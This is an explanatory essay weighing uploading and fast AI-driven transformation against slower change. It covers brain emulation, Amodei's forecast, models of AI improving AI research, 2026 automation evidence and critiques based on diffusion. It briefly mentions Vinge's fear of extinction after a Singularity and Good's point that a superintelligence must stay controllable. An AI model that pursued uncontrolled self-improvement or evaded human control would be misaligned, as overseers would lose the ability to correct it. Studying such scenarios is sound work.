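# Uploading humans or rapidly remaking the world with AI: the case for a fast route to a good future, and the case against it

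## The two fast routes and what their critics deny

One hope for the future is that artificial intelligence (AI) will remake medicine, the economy and government within a few years, rather than the decades that electricity took. In a well-known version of this hope, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI might fit a century of medical progress into a decade. An older hope, which has come mostly from roboticists, philosophers and science-fiction writers, is that people will move into computers. A machine would scan a person's brain in fine detail, a computer would run the resulting model, and the person would go on living there without a body that can fall ill or die.

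Critics of these hopes deny different things. Some think the machines or the copied minds will never exist, and some expect them only after many decades. Others think they may well arrive, but that the result would be terrible, or at least worse than slower reform. Slower reform could mean fixing known evils one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", or first aiming for a middle position from which a very good future is still reachable, which William MacAskill calls "viatopia". Some critics object only to people having no say in the matter.

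### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, trace the term to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Forecasters often quantify it, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. Sarma and colleagues use AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all or nearly all fields. A superintelligence confined to a laboratory might transform nothing, while a much weaker system could transform a great deal if every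 firm and hospital used it.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings, at some suitable level of detail, as well as its outward behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to get the outward results right. A chatbot trained on someone's letters might fool that person's friends, but it would not emulate the person's brain.

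They also give a strict version in symbols. Take a system whose state x changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain would probably fail even the first test. Three neurons are enough to produce chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore relax the standard. Brains are noisy, and meaningful states of mind survive the noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than the noise would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original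 might have behaved. This seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on knowing which properties of a brain matter and which are noise, and critics of emulation focus on this point.

Uploading means creating a whole brain emulation of a person with the aim that the person lives on in it, and an upload is the emulated person who results. This aim distinguishes uploading from other whole brain emulation, which a neuroscientist could do purely for research. A philosopher could also grant that an emulation works perfectly but deny that anybody survived the procedure.

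### How the two routes connect

The two routes are linked mainly because AI may do the research that uploading needs. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that emulating a brain requires a complete database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how the whole brain produces thought. If they are right, the obstacle is an enormous amount of scanning, tracing and measuring, which a large supply of automated researchers might speed up. Otherwise, AI would first have to solve a good deal of neuroscience.

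The two routes are also linked by motive. The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted uploading because he expected machines to overtake people. In Moravec (1989), *After Life*, he complains that a long life loses much of its point if people must spend it listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

The uploading route depends on the AI route more than the reverse. Anyone who expects uploads within a few decades because superintelligence will build them has to answer every doubt about how fast AI will advance. But AI could still remake the economy even if emulating a brain proved impossible.

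### A short history

The idea of moving a mind out of its body is older than the electronic computer. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts, one by one, without a break in consciousness.

The argument about AI dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This reasoning is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it doesn't show how fast the explosion would be. A machine that can design a better successor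 might take a week to do it, or thirty years. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He also called it the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, brought uploading to a wide readership. His best-known scenario is an operation on a patient who stays awake. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes a robot surgeon with billions of microscopic fingers that monitors the exposed brain cells, works out what they are doing, simulates them, and then removes them. Moravec also estimated when computers would be fast enough to simulate a brain. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina carries about ten results a second, and computer-vision programs of the 1980s needed at least 100 instructions to compute each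 one, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions a second. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, and he concluded that a supercomputer would reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

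Moravec's forecast for supercomputers was fairly accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom list a machine that brain modellers were using in 2006 to simulate 10,000 neurons. Its peak speed was 22.4 trillion arithmetical operations a second, which is not quite Moravec's unit but is close enough to compare. By then, something besides raw speed, as Moravec counted it, was holding back human-level machines.

The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the expected break in history its popular name, the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed several ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers or large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the brain. He knew that enthusiasts had been promising intelligent machines for thirty years, so he gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence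 appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he expects AGI by 2029, a date he first gave in 1999, and the Singularity in 2045, a date he reaffirmed to Science Friday. TIME reports that in Kurzweil's Singularity, people merge with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces and become much smarter. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from uploading, because a brain with more and more software attached to it is not a model of that brain.

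Their own roadmap came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Unlike most earlier work, it states its assumptions and calls for experiments that could prove them false. The workshop deliberately left out identity and ethics, so the roadmap covers whether emulation can work but hardly addresses whether anyone should want it. In 2008 they considered emulation a better-defined target than AI, since nobody could measure how far away AI was.

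AI has still moved first. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the old argument has become a practical one mainly because of AI. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026 the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. METR has estimated that later models can complete even longer tasks. Also in February 2026, OpenAI described a new model as its first to be "instrumental in creating itself", which is a modest, human-directed version of the loop that Good had in mind. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2070 when forecasters answered in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, though its definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it themselves,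 say two developments should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI that completes software projects of several weeks unaided, and AI that does more than half of AI research.

### Possible, soon, good, chosen

Whether a thing can happen and whether it would be good are separate questions, and an answer to one settles nothing about the other. Moravec took uploading to be both possible and good: Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, calls his proposals "real, highly desirable, possibilities". Vinge is the clearest case of someone who expected the event and feared it. He thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would. Asked by his own essay how bad the era after it might be, he answered "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. (He could also picture a universe of benevolent gods, so this was dread more than a settled verdict.)

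Vinge cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle for the view that the Singularity cannot happen, and he took their arguments against thinking machines seriously. If they are right, he thought, computers will grow very powerful and then stop improving. People would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. A reader who accepts that the Singularity is impossible can consistently be relieved, believing it would have been bad, or disappointed, believing it would have been good.

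Critics of uploading often argue both that it cannot work and that it would be dreadful. They are entitled to both claims, but the second tends to make an audience suspicious of the first, since people find reasons to disbelieve in what frightens them. A better reason to connect the claims is that the easiest upload to make would be a rough one that leaves out much of what the brain and body do, and a rough copy is more likely to be damaged or to be somebody else. The difficulty of the engineering can therefore affect how good an upload would be, but it does not show that a faithful one would be bad.

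Predicting something is different from hoping for it. Someone who says biological humanity is finished may be celebrating, grieving or only forecasting, and listeners often guess wrong. Good's paper opens with a claim about need: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Vinge made a forecast and added that he would be more comfortable looking back on these events from a thousand years away. Kurzweil both predicts the merger and looks forward to it. A forecaster's hopes are a reason to check the forecast, though they do not make it false. Some of the shortest timelines today, one to four years to AGI, come from leaders of the companies building it.

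"Soon" needs the same care, because people use it for different events. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from its use in ordinary products and from measurable change in society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap may reflect the time it takes to put machines to work, but Sarma and colleagues attribute much of it to how the question was framed, which is a reason not to rely on any single date.

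Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tend to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. Good's deadline has passed, and Vinge's is four years away. A missed date is good evidence that the forecaster's method was flawed, but only weak evidence that the event won't happen.

The remaining issue is consent. Hardly anyone defends uploading people against their will, so a critic who objects only to that has few opponents, but uploading under pressure is harder to judge. Moravec's reason for uploading was that those who stayed behind would be shut out of everything interesting, and a choice made on those terms is free only in a limited sense. Individuals have even less choice about AI, because they can't opt out of the economy everyone else has adopted the way a patient can refuse an operation. Vinge doubted that even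 whole societies could refuse. He argued that each advance brings such a large military and economic advantage that a country which bans it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

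## How AI could bring a century of progress in a decade

In the modest version of the case for fast transformation, very capable AI does the work of scientists, and the debate is over how much this would speed up science. A stronger version adds Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI also does the research that improves AI. Amodei accepts the modest version but plays down the stronger one.

### Amodei's compressed century

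In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and programming. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

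He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he then set the question of timing aside. His forecast covers the five to ten years after powerful AI exists, so a late arrival would not refute it. Someone who doubts that powerful AI will come soon can still accept most of the essay.

The central idea is the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. Economists apply the same concept to workers and machines. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its mice to age may gain little from a cleverer scientist. Amodei lists five things that limit progress once intelligence is abundant.

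The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data can also be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are inherently chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power would let us predict them only slightly further ahead. People also impose constraints through laws, habits and trial requirements, which Amodei thinks have held back nuclear power and even elevators. Finally, physical laws limit how fast signals travel and how much computation fits into a given space.

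Because of these limits, he rejects the idea of an instant transformation, in which a superior intelligence solves every scientific and practical problem within days. He also rejects the opposite view, that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. He credits the writers Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious worry, though he doubts they fully hold it. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner, especially if they could run experiments as well as think. Many of the limits, though not physical laws, also loosen with time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments this year might later find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, or help to redesign the trial system.

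His forecast for biology rests on four premises:

1. Powerful AI would do everything that a biologist does, including designing experiments and having robots or people carry them out.
2. Most progress in biology follows from a small number of discoveries, often new ways of measuring living things or intervening in them.
3. Many more talented researchers would make those discoveries at least ten times as fast.
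4. Clinical trials and regulators would not use up the gain.

Under the first premise, AI runs the laboratory, so it can produce new data as well as analyse it. Biologists often complain that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more of it, which is fair only for a data-analysis tool. In support of the second premise, Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or the mRNA vaccine, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. This is his judgement as a former biologist, and he offers no measurement to support it.

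The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Amodei notes that the same few people often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. Many discoveries also don't depend on each other, so a larger workforce could pursue them at once.

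This is decent evidence that insight is sometimes the scarce input, but it comes from looking back at successes. A discovery that first needed twenty years of slow experiments would not look overdue, and nobody knows how many of the next hundred discoveries will need such experiments. Even if major discoveries do come ten times as fast, they might account for only half of progress, while the other half goes no faster. Overall progress would then run at 5.5 times its old rate, giving 55 years of progress in a decade, which is just within Amodei's range. To reach a century, the rest of biology would have to speed up too, and Amodei claims that it mostly follows from the major discoveries.

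On the fourth premise, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge study to detect its effect. The process moves faster when a treatment works very well, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He therefore thinks a delay of about a year per drug still allows radical change in five to ten years. This is less clear for drugs against ageing, whose effects take decades to appear. Amodei recognises the problem and hopes for better biological markers, which would let researchers judge a treatment without waiting for people to grow old.

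From these premises he concludes that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year. Designing an instrument or testing a drug takes a minimum amount of time, and researchers have to repeat the cycle some minimum number of times because they can't deduce the answers. More researchers can run more cycles at once but can't shorten each one. For the same reason, he is more open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade than to a century in a year.

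He expects the compressed century to bring treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years. He admits that he has no rigorous method for making these predictions. The lifespan figure is the weakest because it extends a past rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75. He concedes that those gains came mostly from saving children from disease, which is a different task from slowing ageing. He is more cautious outside medicine. He calls economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries a "dream scenario", and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will naturally advance peace or democracy.

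Amodei considers uploading "almost certainly possible in principle" but thinks that, even with powerful AI, technical and social obstacles probably put it beyond the five to ten years his forecast covers. Since he expects AI to speed up neuroscience as much as the rest of biology, this implies either that uploading would take more than a century of ordinary neuroscience, or that society would delay it after the science was ready.

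### When AI does the research that improves AI

In a footnote, Amodei says that powerful AI will probably help build even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine because things other than intelligence will become scarce. Many others expect it to matter a great deal. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the head of Meta has called the prospect of an intelligence explosion "compelling", and two widely read forecasts by former OpenAI researchers predict that superintelligence will emerge this way by 2027 or by the end of the decade.

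I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it might not. Researchers usually find the easy ideas first. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, a cleverer machine may still take longer to find the next one.

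Eth and Davidson quantify this contest in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of computer chips is fixed. Any further progress must then come from software, which includes training methods, the design of the model and the tools around it. This restriction is useful because chip factories take years to build, while a company can change its software in an afternoon.

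Eth and Davidson begin by pointing out that training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and soon millions. If each copy matched a top researcher, the company would have a larger research staff than the whole field has today. The first such systems might be much less efficient. If a copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But Eth and Davidson expect efficiency to improve quickly. They estimate that software efficiency already doubles about every six months and guess that the extra researchers could cut that doubling time to a month or two.

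The second step is to work out whether the doublings speed up or slow down. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair will need three months, so progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they will need only a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. The pace stays constant if each doubling needs exactly twice as much work as the one before, because there are twice as many researchers to do it.

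Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. One doubling of software therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The new work needed for each doubling grows by the same factor, while the workforce doubles, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

q = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

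For r = 1.2, total effort has to grow by a factor of about 1.78 for each doubling, so each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, the next takes 5.3 and the one after that 4.8. The times shrink fast enough that even an infinite series of doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months, if no limit intervened. For r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows.

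| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 27 years | no finite time |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | no finite time |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 38 months | about 55 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | about 16 months | just over 16 months |

Infinite progress is an artefact of the formula. Physical limits would stop it somewhere, and Eth and Davidson argue only that there is no particular reason for the limit to lie just above human ability. The thousandfold column is more informative. Raising r from 1 to 1.2 turns steady growth into an explosion in the formula, but it only shortens the time to a thousandfold gain from five years to a little over three. Progress that eventually fizzles can also be fast at first. If the first doubling took one month, then even with r = 0.7 software would improve about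 thirtyfold in slightly under a year.

The value of r is uncertain. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which compared the growth in software efficiency with the growth in research effort. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for reducing the data needed to learn by trial and error. These figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Allowing for both, Eth and Davidson guess that r lies between about 1 and 4.

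That adjustment matters a lot because several of the raw figures are close to 1. The measurements behind them are also rough. For computer vision, Epoch measured research effort by counting authors who had published in the field, and it measured the cost of training a system, whereas the argument above depends on the cost of running one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models of this kind. Chips also became more plentiful while the researchers were working. If some of the progress came from having more computing power to test ideas, an estimate that credits it all to the researchers will be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips.

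Eth and Davidson take this objection seriously. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. Training each new model can also take months. They reply that better software reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training. A company that became 30 times as efficient could make its next model ten times as large and still train it in a third of the time. If each training run were shorter than the last, the need to train new models would delay an explosion but not prevent it. This is possible, but companies would have to use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training, and small experiments would have to be a good guide to what works in large models.

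### A century in a decade without an explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that we should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. This conclusion doesn't depend on r being greater than 1. They think it holds even if there is no software feedback loop, computing power soon stops growing, and software efficiency improves more slowly than it does now.

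The argument is that research has always been short of researchers, and copies of a trained model are cheap. If human research effort would otherwise grow by 3% a year, people would do about 600 times as much research over a century as they do in the first year. To fit that into ten years, humans and AI together would have to average about 60 times as much research a year as people do now. This is much more than the tenfold increase that "a century in a decade" suggests, because the later decades of the century would have had many more researchers than the present. But it is well within reach if companies can run millions of capable copies.

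The calculation assumes that a year of research is worth the same whoever does it and whenever they do it. But sixty teams working at once will duplicate some of each other's work, and they can't use results that don't exist yet. All of Amodei's limits apply too. So the argument is most convincing for fields such as mathematics and software, where researchers can check an idea at a desk, and least convincing for fields where they have to wait for patients to respond to a treatment or for a power station to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss an "industrial explosion", rapid growth in physical production, which would ease the shortage of equipment but take longer to get going.

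The modest version of the case therefore rests on fewer assumptions than the stronger one. Both still depend on AI being able to replace researchers, so the best available test of both is how well AI can automate research today.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

AI systems have become much better at the tasks that make up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, though its systems do not yet design their own successors. It cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that they had saturated the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than finding a new one, however. Anthropic also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview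 could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes tasks that take up to weeks, and a test limited to about two working days can't show how close a model is to that.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research led by its Claude models. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, a very rapid change if it holds up. However, Anthropic was reporting on itself and used its own models to make the ratings, and humans supervised the AI-led work. Because Anthropic sells the models, it has an interest in a high number, though it also has some interest in not alarming regulators.

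AI can lead a quarter of the work without making the whole go much faster. In a system card (the report that accompanies a new model) from the same month, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

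Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's models now produce so much code that human review has become the constraint. By the same law, a smooth rise in the share of automated work could produce very little acceleration for some time and then a great deal. Eth and Davidson note that when AI can do 95% of the tasks, all the human researchers can work on the last 5%, which then gets twenty times as much attention. Automating the last few tasks would matter far more than automating the first quarter.

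Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the loop directly. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement", since some people use it for any feedback at all and others only for fully autonomous progress. They look instead for a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They begin with a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which in its simplest form is

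growth rate of A = L × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A also doubles L. The growth rate then becomes A^(1−β), which rises with A if β is below 1. In this simple case r equals 1/β, so the condition is the same as Eth and Davidson's.

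Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model allows for people still doing much of the research. It has two loops. In the first, software efficiency directly affects the search for new improvements, usually by making them harder to find. In the second, software efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and they help with the search. The strength of each link in a loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

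To apply this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them. On these numbers, the acceleration can't yet sustain itself. AI can still advance quickly because companies keep adding chips and people, but without them progress would gradually slow. They find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

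This need not contradict Eth and Davidson, whose best guess puts r at or above the threshold, because they describe a world in which AI does all the research, while the 9% comes from one in which people still do most of it. The loop could easily be too weak today and strong enough after full automation. Neither estimate is firm. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a short METR note about the paper, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Self-reports are a poor measure of productivity, and the gap between 9% and 15% is small given the uncertainty in both figures. Cunningham and Whitfill have considered bottlenecks including data, experiments and computing power, and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

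The loop may also be stronger for some kinds of research than for others. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argues that AI agents should do well at improving things they can test cheaply, such as the instructions and software tools that surround a model. They should find it harder to improve pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Testing whether a change there will work at full scale is expensive, so choosing what to try may take deep thought. If agents first use up the improvements that are cheap to test, the early acceleration would look impressive and then fade.

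Anthropic is more confident. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures the company considers: progress stalls, AI makes research far more efficient while people still direct it, or AI takes over its own improvement completely. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because the curves show no sign of flattening. This is fairly weak evidence, since a curve that will eventually flatten looks much like an exponential one until it starts to bend. It is better evidence against the claim that progress has already stopped.

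Even a successful explosion in AI research might leave much of the world unchanged for a time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI software, from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy would pay for. A system could become superb at narrow tasks while its broad abilities improve slowly. It would then face Amodei's limiting factors, as well as political and regulatory obstacles that Cunningham and colleagues think could slow deployment substantially.

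## Why critics expect change to take decades

Amodei lists several obstacles that would slow even a powerful AI, but still expects a century of medical progress in a decade. Other writers cite much the same obstacles and expect the change to take several decades. Most of their argument concerns what happens after a system is released, so it would hold even if AI kept improving quickly.

### From invention to ordinary use

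In the usual account of technologies such as electricity, invention comes first, when somebody works out how to generate and carry a current. Other people then turn the invention into products such as lamps and motors, since nobody uses electricity directly. Diffusion, the spread of the invention from first use to ordinary use across an economy, comes last.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) splits diffusion into early adoption, when people learn to use a product, and adaptation, when firms, professions and laws change to suit it. In software, his example, models that write code have improved rapidly, and companies have built them into coding agents, which write and test programs on request. Programmers first used these agents for casual "vibe coding" and have since developed more careful methods. But he thinks adaptation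 has not really started even in software and will take decades. He speculates that firms might eventually stop buying programs made for millions of users, because agents can write one for each team.

These stages run at very different speeds. An AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. A hospital has to test the same model, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before relying on it.

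Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay that they are expanding into a book. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, although the word "normal" has led many readers to think otherwise. They therefore expect transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition, but they deny that it will follow within a few years of a breakthrough.

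In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They found it strange that readers came to agree with them after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. Their theory is about how AI spreads, so a poor model is no evidence for it, and they add that a breakthrough would be no evidence against it. This is consistent, but it means that most AI news can't test the theory.

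### What slows adoption

In safety-critical work, a system has to be dependable as well as capable. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 2025 essay, cites a sepsis-prediction model from the health-records company Epic that performed poorly in real hospitals. Narayanan explains why a good average score can hide this sort of problem. An agent with 70% accuracy might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. The agent benchmarks his team examined did not distinguish between these two cases.

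His team measured reliability separately from accuracy, checking whether an agent behaved consistently, held up under small changes, could tell whether it had succeeded, and failed in recoverable ways. Over roughly two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is a good reason to expect a delay in high-stakes work. It would support a delay of decades only if reliability kept improving at the same slow rate, and two years of data can't show that it will.

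Adoption statistics can also mix risky uses with trivial ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a survey in which a majority of American doctors said they used AI. Much of this use was for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These figures predate the current models, so they are more useful as an example of how to read such surveys than as a measure of what doctors do now.

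Sometimes the obstacle is an institution, and a better AI model does not fix that by itself. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

Firms are also slow to reorganise, and the standard precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, summarises the economic historian Paul David's finding that this substitution yielded almost no measurable gain. The gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Without overhead shafts, architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials.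 Narayanan says this took 40 years and that factories also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

*What Will the "Electrification" of AI Look Like?* gives a similar span for the spread of electricity itself. Edison patented his lightbulb in 1880, but it took until 1925 for more than half of American homes and factories to have electricity. An IMF article (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam was also slow to affect British growth, doing so only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. McElheran (2025) points to research that found a similar lag for AI, because firms must also pay for new processes, retraining and supporting software before they see a return.

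Electrification needed power stations and wiring, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment removes one old source of delay, but they think it speeds up diffusion only slightly, because people still have to change how they work. Precedents such as electrification are good evidence that reorganisation can take decades, but there are too few of them to establish the minimum time it takes.

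### Output and its slowest part

Economists have an argument for slow change that doesn't depend on historical analogy. If a product needs several tasks and one of them stays slow, improving the others soon stops helping. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, trace this "weak-link" argument to Michael Kremer and Charles Jones, and note that Jones and others later applied it to AI. If automated and human tasks are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other, even fully automating some tasks brings only a finite gain.

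The size of the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. It is zero for left and right shoes, and very high for two brands of petrol. Below 1, the inputs are complements. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software. To see what this implies, let X be the code that AI supplies and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. If the two have equal weight (an assumption to keep the sum simple), output Y is

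Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. With X and H both at 1, output is 1. If AI doubles X while H stays the same, output rises to about 1.21. Even an infinite X would raise output only to about 1.26, so at this elasticity most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling.

Amdahl's law applies the same logic to time. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, six for design and four for trials that nobody can speed up. If AI makes design 100 times faster, design takes about three weeks (0.06 years) and the whole programme takes 4.06 years, so it runs about 2.5 times as fast. Making design a million times faster would save only about three more weeks, because the trials would still take four years.

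More generally, if a fraction s of the original time can't be compressed, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires that at most a tenth of the original time be incompressible. In this programme that means trials of a year or less, and at exactly a year it would also need design to take no time at all. Once design is 100 times faster, nearly all further progress has to come from the trials:

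| Length of trials | Length of programme | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4.06 years | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 2.06 years | 4.9 |
| 1 year | 1.06 years | 9.4 |
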